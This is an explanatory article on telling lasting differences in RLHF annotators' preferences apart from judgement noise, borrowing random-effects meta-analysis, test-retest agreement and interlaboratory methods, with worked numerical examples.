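# Telling real preference differences from sampling noise with the heterogeneity methods of meta-analysis

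## What is the question, and where do the methods come from?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgement. A person reads a prompt and two responses, usually both written by a language model, and picks the better one. The company uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. It then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge are called annotators, and their judgements are the reward data. An item is either a prompt with two responses to compare or a single response to rate on a scale.

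Annotators who judge the same item often disagree. They may want different things from a chatbot, or each may be answering unreliably, in which case the same people could split differently next week. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when several trials of one drug get different results. They have to work out whether the drug really works better in some settings than in others or whether the trials just had too few patients. Their methods for this belong to meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies. Little of the mathematics is specific to medicine, so it is natural to try them on annotators.

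### From comparisons to one score

Preference data collection looks much the same everywhere. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a query with responses A and B side by side and chose one of five answers, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Other interfaces ask for a thumbs up or a rating from 1 to 5. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, an RLHF course lecture, that almost everyone in practice trains on the pairwise choices and reduces each to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference.

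The number of people who judge each item varies between datasets. The 6,858 website comparisons in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) come from the public site Arena, where the user who wrote the prompt casts the only vote, and that vote serves as the true label. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000, has three to five. Human comparisons are still used alongside automatically built ones. The training pool for *RightDiff* (2026), for example, mixes human annotations from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, with pairs of computer programs in which one has a planted bug.

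The standard way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write it as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator picks A. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores under which the choices that annotators actually made are most probable. Only the gap matters, since adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

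Suppose five annotators judge one item and three choose A. Taken alone, this item best fits a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 4–1 vote would give 1.39. A contested item therefore looks like a weak preference for A, even if three annotators find A far better and two find B far better.

The formula implies this for a single item, but a reward model learns from many items at once and can become more confident than the votes warrant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that the models favoured one response about as firmly on contested items as on items where the annotators agreed. Many developers take a majority vote before training, which turns a 3–2 split into a win for A and drops the two dissenting votes. But training on every individual label did not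 make the models any better at separating contested items from agreed ones.

The Bradley-Terry formula also does not specify where the uncertainty comes from. Liu and colleagues point out that in the usual reading, all annotators share one preference mechanism, so whoever gets the item has the same 60% chance of choosing A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives a model of the same type by assuming instead that each annotator is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias, so the only randomness is in which annotator the developer happens to ask.

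### What a 3–2 vote can mean

One MultiPref item has the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first response discusses factors to consider in 356 words. The second says in 53 words that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. Suppose five annotators judge this item and three prefer the short response.

Perhaps three of the five like short answers and two like long ones, and all five would choose the same way again. This is preference heterogeneity: lasting differences between people in what they prefer on the same item. Collecting more votes will not remove these differences; it will only give a more precise estimate of how many people like short answers. The developer here needs a model that can represent several groups, or at least a spread of preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) represents the spread, using reward models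 that learn from several annotations per comparison and predict a standard deviation as well as a mean.

But perhaps none of the five has a firm view, and each would pick the short response about six times in ten. This is judgement noise, the variation in one person's answers when asked about the same item again. There are no groups to model, so the developer should collect more labels until the shared lean is clear, or accept that the item is close to a tie and give it little weight. For a 60% share, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five votes and about 7 with fifty.

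The labels may also differ because something went wrong in collecting them. Two annotators may have skimmed the long response, or the instructions may have asked for the "more helpful" answer without explaining the word. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third looks for something to act on. More labels under the same instructions would repeat the fault, so the developer has to rewrite the instructions or screen the annotators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for the related problem of annotators whose standards drift over time.

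Annotators often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as contested, leaving out those where annotators had only slight preferences. In samples of the contested pairs, they identified length as a cause in 38% and 44% of cases, and faults in the responses, which some annotators may miss or forgive, in 14% and 24%. They inferred these causes from reading the items, which is weaker evidence of a real difference in preference than annotators giving the same answers twice. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had rated an identical exchange (a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting) at 10, 50 and 100 out of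 100 on three occasions.

A developer who mistakes real differences in preference for noise trains one chatbot for the majority and treats everyone else's answers as error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups. The opposite mistake leads a developer to spend money building personalised models of people whose answers would change if they were asked again.

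The choice can also change what a model learns to treat as harmful. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This filter removes noise if those annotators were careless, but it removes a minority opinion if some of them really had a more permissive view of harm. The measure of inconsistency can't fully distinguish these cases because it compares a person's ratings of similar prompts, not identical ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

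### How medicine handles trials that disagree

Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, explain the medical problem with two imaginary sets of ten trials, all testing the same blood-pressure drug against a control. Both sets produce the same average result, −0.33, with the same uncertainty around it. A result of −0.33 means that the drug lowers blood pressure by about a third of a standard deviation more than the control does.

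In one set, the ten results lie close together, no further apart than chance would put them, and −0.33 is the best estimate of a single effect that the drug has everywhere. In the other set, the results scatter widely, and −0.33 is an average over effects that really differ, perhaps because some trials enrolled older patients or gave higher doses. A doctor who sees only the average can't tell which is the case, just as someone who sees only a reward score of 0.41 can't tell whether five annotators were unsure or split into two camps.

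Some differences between studies are real. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* revisits an analysis of thirteen studies of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, which found that the vaccine gave more protection further from the equator. But the later studies took place nearer the equator, so latitude and year of publication are confounded, as Viechtbauer warns in *Studies on the Effectiveness of the BCG Vaccine Against Tuberculosis*. This makes it hard to tell why the studies differ, even though the analysis shows that they do.

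To decide whether results vary more than chance would explain, a statistician needs to know how much variation chance produces. Suppose one trial finds an effect of −0.1 and another finds −0.6. If each has a standard error of 0.3, chance alone typically puts two such trials about 0.4 apart, so the gap of 0.5 is weak evidence of a real difference. If each has a standard error of 0.05, the typical chance gap is 0.07, and the observed gap is seven times that. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) therefore list two basic inputs from each study, an estimate and its standard error, in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook that the Cochrane network uses for its medical reviews.

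### The random-effects model

The model behind these methods has one line:

$$y_j = \theta_j + e_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the reported result of study $j$. The study's true effect, $\theta_j$, is the result it would have given with unlimited patients under its own conditions, and $e_j$ is sampling error. The true effects vary from study to study around a mean $\mu$ (mu) with variance $\tau^2$ (tau-squared). The sampling error has mean zero and variance $v_j$, the square of the study's standard error. If $\tau^2$ is zero, every study has the same true effect and the results differ only because of sampling error.

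In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) start from this form without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of true effects. The more common version, which *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* uses, also assumes that the true effects are normally distributed. Deeks and colleagues explain that the model treats the differences between true effects as if they were random because nobody knows what causes them.

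When the errors are independent of the true effects, the variance of a reported result is $\tau^2 + v_j$, so reported results spread more widely than true effects. With a $\tau$ of 0.2 and standard errors of 0.3, the results have a standard deviation of about 0.36, nearly twice that of the true effects. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues warn against reading a histogram of study results as a picture of the true effects. Estimating $\tau^2$ means removing the known error variance from the observed spread, and estimators differ in how they do this.

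Liu and colleagues list random-effects models for paired comparisons among the statistical tools relevant to disagreement in reward data.

| In a meta-analysis | For annotators judging one item | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Study $j$ | Annotator $j$ | Yes |
| The study's true effect, $\theta_j$ | The annotator's true position on the item | Yes |
| Variance between studies, $\tau^2$ | Between-annotator variance | Yes |
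| The study's standard error, squared to give $v_j$ | Judgement noise, as the within-annotator variance | **Not by itself** |

An annotator's true position on an item is the average answer they would give if they saw it again and again without remembering it. For ratings this is a point on the scale, and for votes it is the probability of choosing A. If A is the short necklace answer, an annotator who always chooses it has a true position of 1, and one who chooses it six times in ten has a true position of 0.6.

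The model suits annotators better than it suits trials in one respect, because a developer can draw annotators at random from a real pool. Higgins and colleagues concede that, on the classical interpretation, the population of studies behind the model is imaginary.

The model has only two terms for the three explanations of a split vote. Lasting differences in taste go into $\tau^2$, while unsureness and one-off slips go into $v_j$. But an annotator who misreads the instructions the same way every time also has a stable position, so the model counts the misreading as a difference between annotators, just like a difference in taste. Meta-analysis has the same weakness with badly run trials. Deeks and colleagues note that flaws in study methods also create differences, and that in practice these are very hard to tell from differences between patients or treatments.

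The last row of the table is the hard one. A trial with 200 patients reports a standard error along with its result, calculated from the variation among its 200 observations. An annotator who votes once gives only one observation, so we can't tell from it how easily the vote could have gone the other way. Adding more people who each vote once doesn't solve this. Most reward data have this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

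## Can a split vote show that people differ?

If each annotator votes only once, a split vote can't show that people differ. A population of unsure people can produce exactly the same votes as a population of people with firm but opposite views. *The drugs don't work, or do they moderately?*, a 2004 article from the University of Glasgow, gives an example of the same problem in a medical trial, where 1,000 patients each try a new treatment once and 700 respond. The results fit equally well whether the treatment always works for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or works 70% of the time for everyone.

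### Why the votes come out the same

Suppose a developer picks annotators at random from a large pool and asks each to vote once on the same item. Annotator $j$ has a true position $\theta_j$, the probability that they choose A. The developer doesn't know whom the draw will produce, so the chance that the next vote goes to A is the average of $\theta_j$ over the whole pool. Call this average $p$. Every draw has the same chance $p$ and the draws are independent, so the number of votes for A among $n$ annotators follows the binomial distribution:

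$$P(k \text{ votes for A}) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula contains the average position and nothing about how widely individual positions spread around it.

When $p = 0.6$, each person in a torn population chooses A 60% of the time, while in a split population 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. With five annotators, both populations give a 3–2 vote for A 34.6% of the time and a unanimous vote 8.8% of the time (7.8% for A and 1.0% for B), so even a 5–0 vote doesn't rule out a split population.

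The variance of a single vote shows where the information goes:

$$p(1-p) = \text{average of } \theta_j(1-\theta_j) + \tau^2$$

The first term on the right is judgement noise and the second is the between-annotator variance, $\tau^2$. For $p = 0.6$ they add up to 0.24. In the torn population all of this is noise, and in the split population all of it is $\tau^2$. If half the annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the noise is 0.15 and $\tau^2$ is 0.09. The votes determine the total, but not how much of it is noise and how much is $\tau^2$.

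Even with 5,000 annotators voting once each, the developer would know $p$ to within a percentage point or two but couldn't tell how much of the split comes from differences between people and how much from noise in each person's choices. For any given $p$, $\tau^2$ could be anywhere from zero to $p(1-p)$. If 95% of the pool would choose A, then $\tau^2$ is at most 0.0475, so near-unanimity in a large sample limits how much people can differ.

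In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this result for anonymous votes, where the developer can't tell which votes came from the same person. They also allow for people who have no preference but have to pick something. A 60% share for A could then come from a population in which 20% firmly prefer A and the other 80% flip a coin. They show that, for any two populations with the same average vote, a test based on the votes alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. In their simulation, a decision rule given 512 single votes per item did about as well as guessing when it had to choose between averaging the disagreement away, personalising the model and asking annotators for more information.

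Statisticians study the same problem using coins with unknown biases. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) describes a method that uses $t$ tosses of every coin to estimate the first $t$ moments of the distribution of biases. One toss per coin therefore gives the mean but not the variance, which requires the second moment. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, cite a lower bound on any method's error. They measure error as the average distance probability would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With $t$ tosses per coin, the worst-case expected error exceeds $1/(4t)$, or 0.25 for one toss, however many coins there are. The torn and split populations above are 0.48 apart on this measure, so any single estimate must be off by at least 0.24 for one of them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

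### Do many different items help?

Having thousands of items in a dataset doesn't help if the votes are anonymous, even though a taste for long answers should affect many of them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of items, one can replace a torn population with a split one on a single item without changing the expected votes on the others.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that one comparison per user can't reveal the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many users. The proof is for reward models in which each person weighs the features of a response in their own way. Suppose half the users have one set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite. The two halves then cancel out on every possible pair, so the vote is 50–50 whether their tastes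 are mild or extreme.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that votes don't even determine the average reward. Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own reward gap between A and B. If everyone has a gap of 0.41 in A's favour, A gets 60% of the votes. But A also gets about 60% if three quarters of the annotators have a gap of 1.39 in its favour and the rest have a gap of 4.6 against it. In that case the average gap is −0.11, so A has the lower average reward even though it gets most of the votes.

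### What happens if someone computes Q and tau-squared anyway

Meta-analysis software will accept single votes as long as the user supplies a variance for each. Code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. The heterogeneity statistic Q adds up the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by its sampling variance:

$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{(y_j - \bar{y})^2}{v_j}$$

If sampling error were the only source of spread, Q would average about $n - 1$. When every annotator has the same within-annotator variance $v$, a standard estimate of $\tau^2$ is $s^2 - v$, set to zero if negative, where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the votes. I-squared is the estimated share of the observed variance that isn't sampling error. It equals $(Q - (n-1))/Q$, also set to zero if negative.

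Any 3–2 vote has $s^2 = 0.30$, so the answer depends entirely on $v$. The usual formula for the variance of a proportion based on one vote is $y(1-y)$, which is zero whether $y$ is 0 or 1. Taken literally, that means the annotator would always give the same answer. Other common choices for $v$ lead to very different results:

| How the analyst sets the variance of one vote | Q | Estimated $\tau^2$ | I-squared |
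|---|---|---|---|
| From the annotator's own vote: $v = 0$ | Infinite | 0.30 | 100% |
| From the vote share on the item: $v = 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ | 5 | 0.06 | 20% |
| By adding half a vote to each side and using log-odds: $v = 2.67$ | 2.17 | 0 | 0% |

The first row uses the limit as $v$ shrinks to zero, because Q would divide by zero at $v = 0$. This convention treats every disagreement as a real difference between people. When the variance comes from the item's vote share, Q equals the number of annotators for every vote that isn't unanimous, so five annotators produce an I-squared of 20% whether they split 3–2 or 4–1. The half-vote correction, which meta-analysts often use for trials with no events, has the opposite fault from the first convention. It turns the votes into +1.10 and −1.10 with a variance so large that Q stays below $n - 1$ for any split among any number of annotators,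 so I-squared is always zero.

All three results would be the same whether the five people came from the torn population, where the true $\tau^2$ is zero, or the split one, where it is 0.24. A reported value of 100% or 0% therefore reflects the convention used for single votes.

### Extra spread across items measures something else

A developer with five votes on each of 10,000 items may find that the counts vary more than a binomial distribution with a single $p$ predicts, with too many 5–0 and 0–5 results. The standard model for such data is the beta-binomial, which gives each item its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and estimates how widely those probabilities spread. This spread measures differences between items, so it doesn't by itself show that people's preferences differ.

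But the unit here is the item, so each item is a coin and each annotator's vote is a toss. The five votes in each count come from different people judging the same item, so the fitted spread describes how items differ in popularity. To learn how people differ on one item, we would need each person to judge it more than once, so that each person is a coin and each judgment is a toss.

Two invented datasets show how badly the reading can fail. In the first, every annotator chooses A with probability 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half. The average is 0.6, and the number of votes for A has a variance of 3.0 across items, compared with 1.2 for a binomial with that average. The beta-binomial fit finds a large spread even though $\tau^2$ is zero on every item. In the second, 60% of people always choose A on each item and the other 40% always choose B. The counts are then exactly binomial,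 so the fit should find almost no extra spread even though people differ as much as a 60% share allows.

Beta-binomial fits still help show whether some responses are more popular than others. If the data include annotator identifiers, an analyst can also group votes by person and look for habits, such as usually choosing the longer response. Such habits are evidence that people differ, but using them to estimate $\tau^2$ for one item requires an assumption about how they carry over to that item.

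### A reward model that predicts a spread

A related problem affects the reward models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They are Gaussian: a response's reward is a draw from a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

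The paper's first proposition is that every such probability stays the same if a constant is added to all the means, or if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. For example, A gets 60% of the votes when both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 0.36, and also when both are 10 and the means differ by 3.6. Comparisons therefore can't determine the size of the spread. Bradley-Terry avoids the scaling problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance.

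This proposition is weaker than the result about single votes. It rules out learning the zero point and unit of the reward scale, but a developer could in principle set both by convention. It doesn't rule out learning from many comparisons that one response has twice the spread of another, provided the normal model is right. But the trained Gaussian model's predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the spread was hard to interpret on its own.

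The proposed remedy is to add labels that say whether each response's reward exceeds two fixed quality thresholds, $t_1 < t_2$, which the paper calls anchors. The probability of exceeding threshold $k$ is $q_k = \Phi((r - t_k)/s)$. Writing $z_k$ for $\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the two equations have one solution:

$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s z_1$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time has $z_1$ of about 1 and $z_2$ of about −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The thresholds stay fixed when the means and standard deviations are rescaled, so they supply the missing zero point and unit. One threshold would give only the ratio $(r - t_1)/s$.

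The solution assumes a normal distribution. If half of a population rates a response at −2 and half at +2 with no noise, 50% of ratings exceed each threshold. The denominator $z_1 - z_2$ is then zero, and the formula has no finite answer. A developer would most want to measure the spread when a population is divided into two camps like this.

In simulations with known means and standard deviations, the model with two anchors recovered both, while the Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone did not. The two-anchor model kept its advantage when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels. They also trained models on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. These datasets have no threshold labels, so the researchers scored each response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with a DeepSeek language model as judge, and set the thresholds at the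 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table gives accuracy for models of about 8 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, and for the scorers alone. Both benchmarks test whether a model picks the preferred response from a pair, and PPE-P uses human preferences.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Gaussian, comparisons only | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian with Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 61.3% |
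| Gaussian with DeepSeek-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| Skywork alone | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-Flash alone | 81.7% | 57.6% |

The gain on RewardBench is large, but it is weak evidence that a better estimate of the spread caused the gain. Skywork alone beats every model trained with its labels, and none of the baselines had the anchor labels, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model's judgement of quality. Copying can't explain all of it, because the model with DeepSeek-Flash anchors slightly outperformed DeepSeek-Flash itself. On PPE-P, the gain over the plain Gaussian model is at most 0.4 percentage points. When trained on HelpSteer2, the plain Gaussian model scored 88.2% on RewardBench and the anchored versions scored between 87.6% and 88.8%.

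### What the recovered spread contains

Perfect anchors would fix the measuring scale, but the recovered spread still wouldn't separate differences between people from judgement noise. If each annotator judges the response once, the thresholds give only the total variance from the random-effects model, $s^2 = \tau^2 + v$. A standard deviation of 1 could come from a split population, whose members differ and never waver, or from a torn one, whose members are identical and waver a lot. The simulations couldn't have detected this problem because they don't model individual people. They draw votes independently from one probability per comparison. The paper gives both five and ten as the number of votes per comparison, but the problem exists with either number.

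With human threshold labels, $s$ would also include differences in strictness, which don't cause any disagreement about which response is better. Some people rate everything low. This affects whether each response passes a fixed threshold, but it cancels out when one person compares A with B.

The labels in the actual experiments are even further from human disagreement. Each automated scorer scored each response once, so the anchor labels contain no repeated judgements and no variation between people. The model has to infer a response's probability of passing a threshold from other responses it treats as similar, and its spread will partly reflect how hard the scorer's verdict is to predict. Split human votes do enter through the comparison part of training, but the researchers discarded all pairs with an exactly even vote, which removed the most contested items.

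A spread that combines real differences with noise can still be useful. When the researchers used the trained models to pick the best of several responses, subtracting a multiple of $s$ from the mean improved the choices, as scored by a separate reward model. This may be enough for a developer who wants to avoid risky responses, whatever the source of the uncertainty. But a developer deciding whether to personalise a chatbot needs to know whether people's preferences differ, and $s$ is no better than a 3–2 vote at showing that.

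*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a similar quantity, a scale that adjusts how strongly training responds to each preference, but doesn't assume that the scale measures annotation noise, because disagreement can have other causes. Its analysis also shows that variation in response length can change the fitted scale even when the strength of the preferences stays the same. To split such a spread into $\tau^2$ and $v$, a developer needs more data than a single vote per person, such as the same person's answers to the same item on separate occasions.

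## What data separate real differences from noise?

Asking the same people about the same item twice is the most direct way to separate real differences from noise, but it doubles the cost of labelling. Cheaper data can separate them partly, or fully under stronger assumptions.

| Data | What they identify | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| The same people judge the same item twice | The between-annotator variance, $\tau^2$, on that item | People answer afresh, and their positions stay the same in between |
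| Several groups judge the same item, one vote per person | Differences between the groups' average positions | The annotators are a random draw from each group and work under the same conditions |
| The same people judge many items once each | Habits and tastes that recur across items | The model includes whatever those tastes depend on |
| People repeat a small subset of the items | The average noise, for use on the other items | The other items are as noisy as the subset |

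### Asking the same person twice

Let $a$ be the test-retest agreement, the chance that one annotator gives the same answer on both occasions. Let $b$ be the inter-annotator agreement, the chance that two different annotators give the same answer. Annotator $j$ chooses A with probability $\theta_j$. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, this annotator chooses A twice with probability $\theta_j^2$ and B twice with probability $(1-\theta_j)^2$. Averaged over the whole pool, this gives

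$$a = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } \theta_j(1-\theta_j)$$

Two different people drawn at random each choose A with probability $p$, the average position, so

$$b = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

The variance of a single vote, $p(1-p)$, is the average of $\theta_j(1-\theta_j)$ plus $\tau^2$. Subtracting $b$ from $a$ therefore leaves $2\tau^2$:

$$\tau^2 = \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad \text{real share of the disagreement} = \frac{\tau^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

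In the torn population, where everyone chooses A 60% of the time, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.52, so the variance and the real share are correctly zero. In the split population, where 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, $b$ is still 0.52 but $a$ is 1, so the variance is 0.24 and the real share is correctly 100%. Saravanan and colleagues prove the same identity with votes coded as +1 and −1. Their coding makes the variance four times as large, so the gap equals half the variance instead of twice it.

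Now suppose that annotators repeat their own answer 80% of the time and agree with each other 65% of the time. The variance between annotators is (0.80 − 0.65)/2 = 0.075. Two annotators disagree on 35% of votes, and one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer on 20%, so real differences account for 0.15/0.35, or about 43%, of the disagreement. Noise accounts for the rest, even though an annotator who repeats 80% of their answers sounds reliable.

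Both rates can be averages over many items, as long as $b$ compares people who judged the same item. The formula then gives the average $\tau^2$, and contested items count more toward the real share.

Repeated votes also let analysts estimate the within-annotator variance that a random-effects model needs. Suppose five annotators split 3–2 for A and vote again a week later, and one of the three A voters switches to B. Counting A as 1 and B as 0, their average votes are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which have a sample variance of 0.25. The estimated variance of a single vote is 0.5 for the annotator who switched and 0 for the other four, for an average of 0.1. An average of two votes has half that variance, so $v$ is 0.05 and the between-annotator variance $\tau^2$ is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The agreement rates give the same estimate. Four of the five people repeated their vote, and 16 of the 40 pairs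 of votes from different people match, so $\tau^2$ is (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.20. If two of the A voters and one of the B voters had switched, the estimate would have been −0.025, which analysts would set to zero.

The same reasoning works for ratings on a scale, with correlations in place of agreement rates. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated the dominance of unfamiliar faces twice. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with their own earlier ratings and 0.37 with other people's. For ratings of gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79. If everyone's ratings have the same spread, these gaps mean that lasting differences between people make up 25% of the variance in dominance ratings and 8% in gender ratings. But people disagree much less about gender, and lasting differences account for about 40% of the disagreement in both cases.

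Someone who is weighing two good answers and someone who has no preference but has to pick one will both change their vote when a comparison is repeated, so repeats alone can't show why an annotator is unreliable. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" button identifies the second group, and that a developer needs both repeats and the button to tell all the cases apart.

### How laboratories solved the same problem

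When several laboratories measure the iron content of the same powder, their results differ, partly because every measurement is slightly off and partly because each laboratory has its own instruments, staff and calibration. To separate these sources, researchers usually send every laboratory portions of one uniform sample to measure several times. The variance among one laboratory's own results is called the repeatability variance. The variance among single results from different laboratories is called the reproducibility variance. It includes the repeatability variance, and subtracting that leaves the variance between laboratories.

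This closely matches the situation with annotators, where the laboratory corresponds to the annotator and the powder to the item. In the example with 80% and 65% agreement, the repeatability variance is $(1-a)/2$, or 0.10, and the reproducibility variance is $(1-b)/2$, or 0.175. The agreement identity subtracts the first from the second.

Some of the tools of meta-analysis come from this work. In 1970, John Mandel and Robert Paule of the US National Bureau of Standards published their method for combining results from laboratories that had made different numbers of measurements. In *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses*, Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019) test it and three other methods for estimating the variance between studies, using a measure of effect common in ecology.

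Preference data differ from laboratory measurements in two important ways. The powder has a true iron content, so a chemist can treat any variance between laboratories as error and try to remove it, whereas a developer may want to keep the variance between annotators because it can reflect what people want. An organiser can also hide a repeat measurement from a laboratory's staff by sending the same powder under two code numbers, but it's much harder to disguise a prompt and two responses that an annotator has already read.

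### Remembered answers and changes of mind

People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes $a$ too high. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the second answers are copies from memory and the rest are fresh. The observed agreement is then $m + (1-m)a$, and the apparent real share becomes

$$m + (1-m) \times \text{true share}$$

In the torn population, where the true share is zero, the apparent share is 30% if 30% of the second answers are copies. In the example with 80% and 65% agreement, if a fifth of the second answers were copies, the true $a$ would be 0.75 and the real share would be 29% instead of 43%.

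In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) measured how much memory affects repeated ratings of images. Fifty people rated the beauty of 75 images, each labeled with an arbitrary first name, on a scale from 1 to 7. They later rated the images again, and in a separate block they saw only the names and tried to recall their ratings. The standard deviation of the change in rating was 0.91 with the image and about 2.23 with only the name. Assuming that people weight memory and fresh perception by how precise each is, Pombo and colleagues calculated that the standard deviation would have been 1.00 without memory, so memory lowered it by about a tenth. The effect was similarly small for sets of nine or more images, but with a single image memory accounted for half of the measured variance.

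This is encouraging for developers who mix repeats among many other items, but the effect could be larger for preference votes, because it's easier to remember choosing the short answer than where you left a slider. The experiment may also understate how well people remember the images themselves, since an arbitrary name is a poor reminder of a picture.

A longer gap between repeats helps, and so does changing the order of the responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point on a five-point scale. When people vote for the better response, reversal also exposes annotators who always click on the left. They look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but change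 their vote every time it is reversed. If the order is random on each occasion, this habit counts as noise.

Changes of mood or mind have the opposite effect and lower $a$. Suppose that between the two sessions a fifth of the split population change their minds and take new positions at random, in the same 60–40 proportions. Test-retest agreement falls from 1 to about 0.90 and the real share from 100% to 80%, though everybody had a firm view on both occasions. Whether this is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. A bad mood that lasts for one session isn't a lasting preference, so a developer who wants to personalise a chatbot should count it as noise. With repeats only within a single session, it would be counted as a real difference. A permanent change of mind is harder to classify, and two occasions aren't enough to distinguish it from a passing mood.

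People can also change together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, their first ratings had little correlation with one another. When two of them rated the texts again, their new ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and old ratings. Taking $b$ from the second round would therefore make $a$ lower than $b$ and give a negative variance.

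The solution is to calculate $b$ across sessions too, by comparing one person's first answer with another person's second answer. Suppose everyone chooses A half the time in the first session and 90% of the time in the second, so people never differ in their preferences. Self-agreement is 0.50. Agreement between people averages 0.66 within sessions, but across sessions it is 0.50, the same as self-agreement, which gives the correct variance of zero.

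### Treating groups as studies

Even if nobody judges an item twice, a developer can still use meta-analysis by treating countries, professions or age groups as the studies. Each group's result is the share of its annotators who choose A. If annotators are drawn at random from the group and each votes once, the number of votes for A is binomial, regardless of how many people in the group have firm preferences and how many are torn. The sampling variance of the share is then $p_g(1-p_g)/n_g$, where $p_g$ is the average probability that a member of the group chooses A and $n_g$ is the number of voters. The developer can estimate this variance from the votes and apply the standard methods of meta-analysis.

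Suppose 100 people in each of four countries vote on the same item, and the shares for A are 50%, 55%, 65% and 70%. The variance of the four shares is 0.0083, and their average sampling variance is 0.0023. The difference, 0.0060, is the estimated variance between countries, or a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Q is 10.8, compared with an expected value of about 3 if the countries didn't differ, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

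The overall vote is 60–40, so a single vote has a variance of 0.24. Differences between countries account for 0.006 of that. The other 0.234 lies within countries, and we can't tell from single votes whether it is noise or real differences between people. The variance between countries is therefore only a minimum for $\tau^2$. If every country had the same 60–40 split between people with firm and opposite views, it would be zero even though people really differed.

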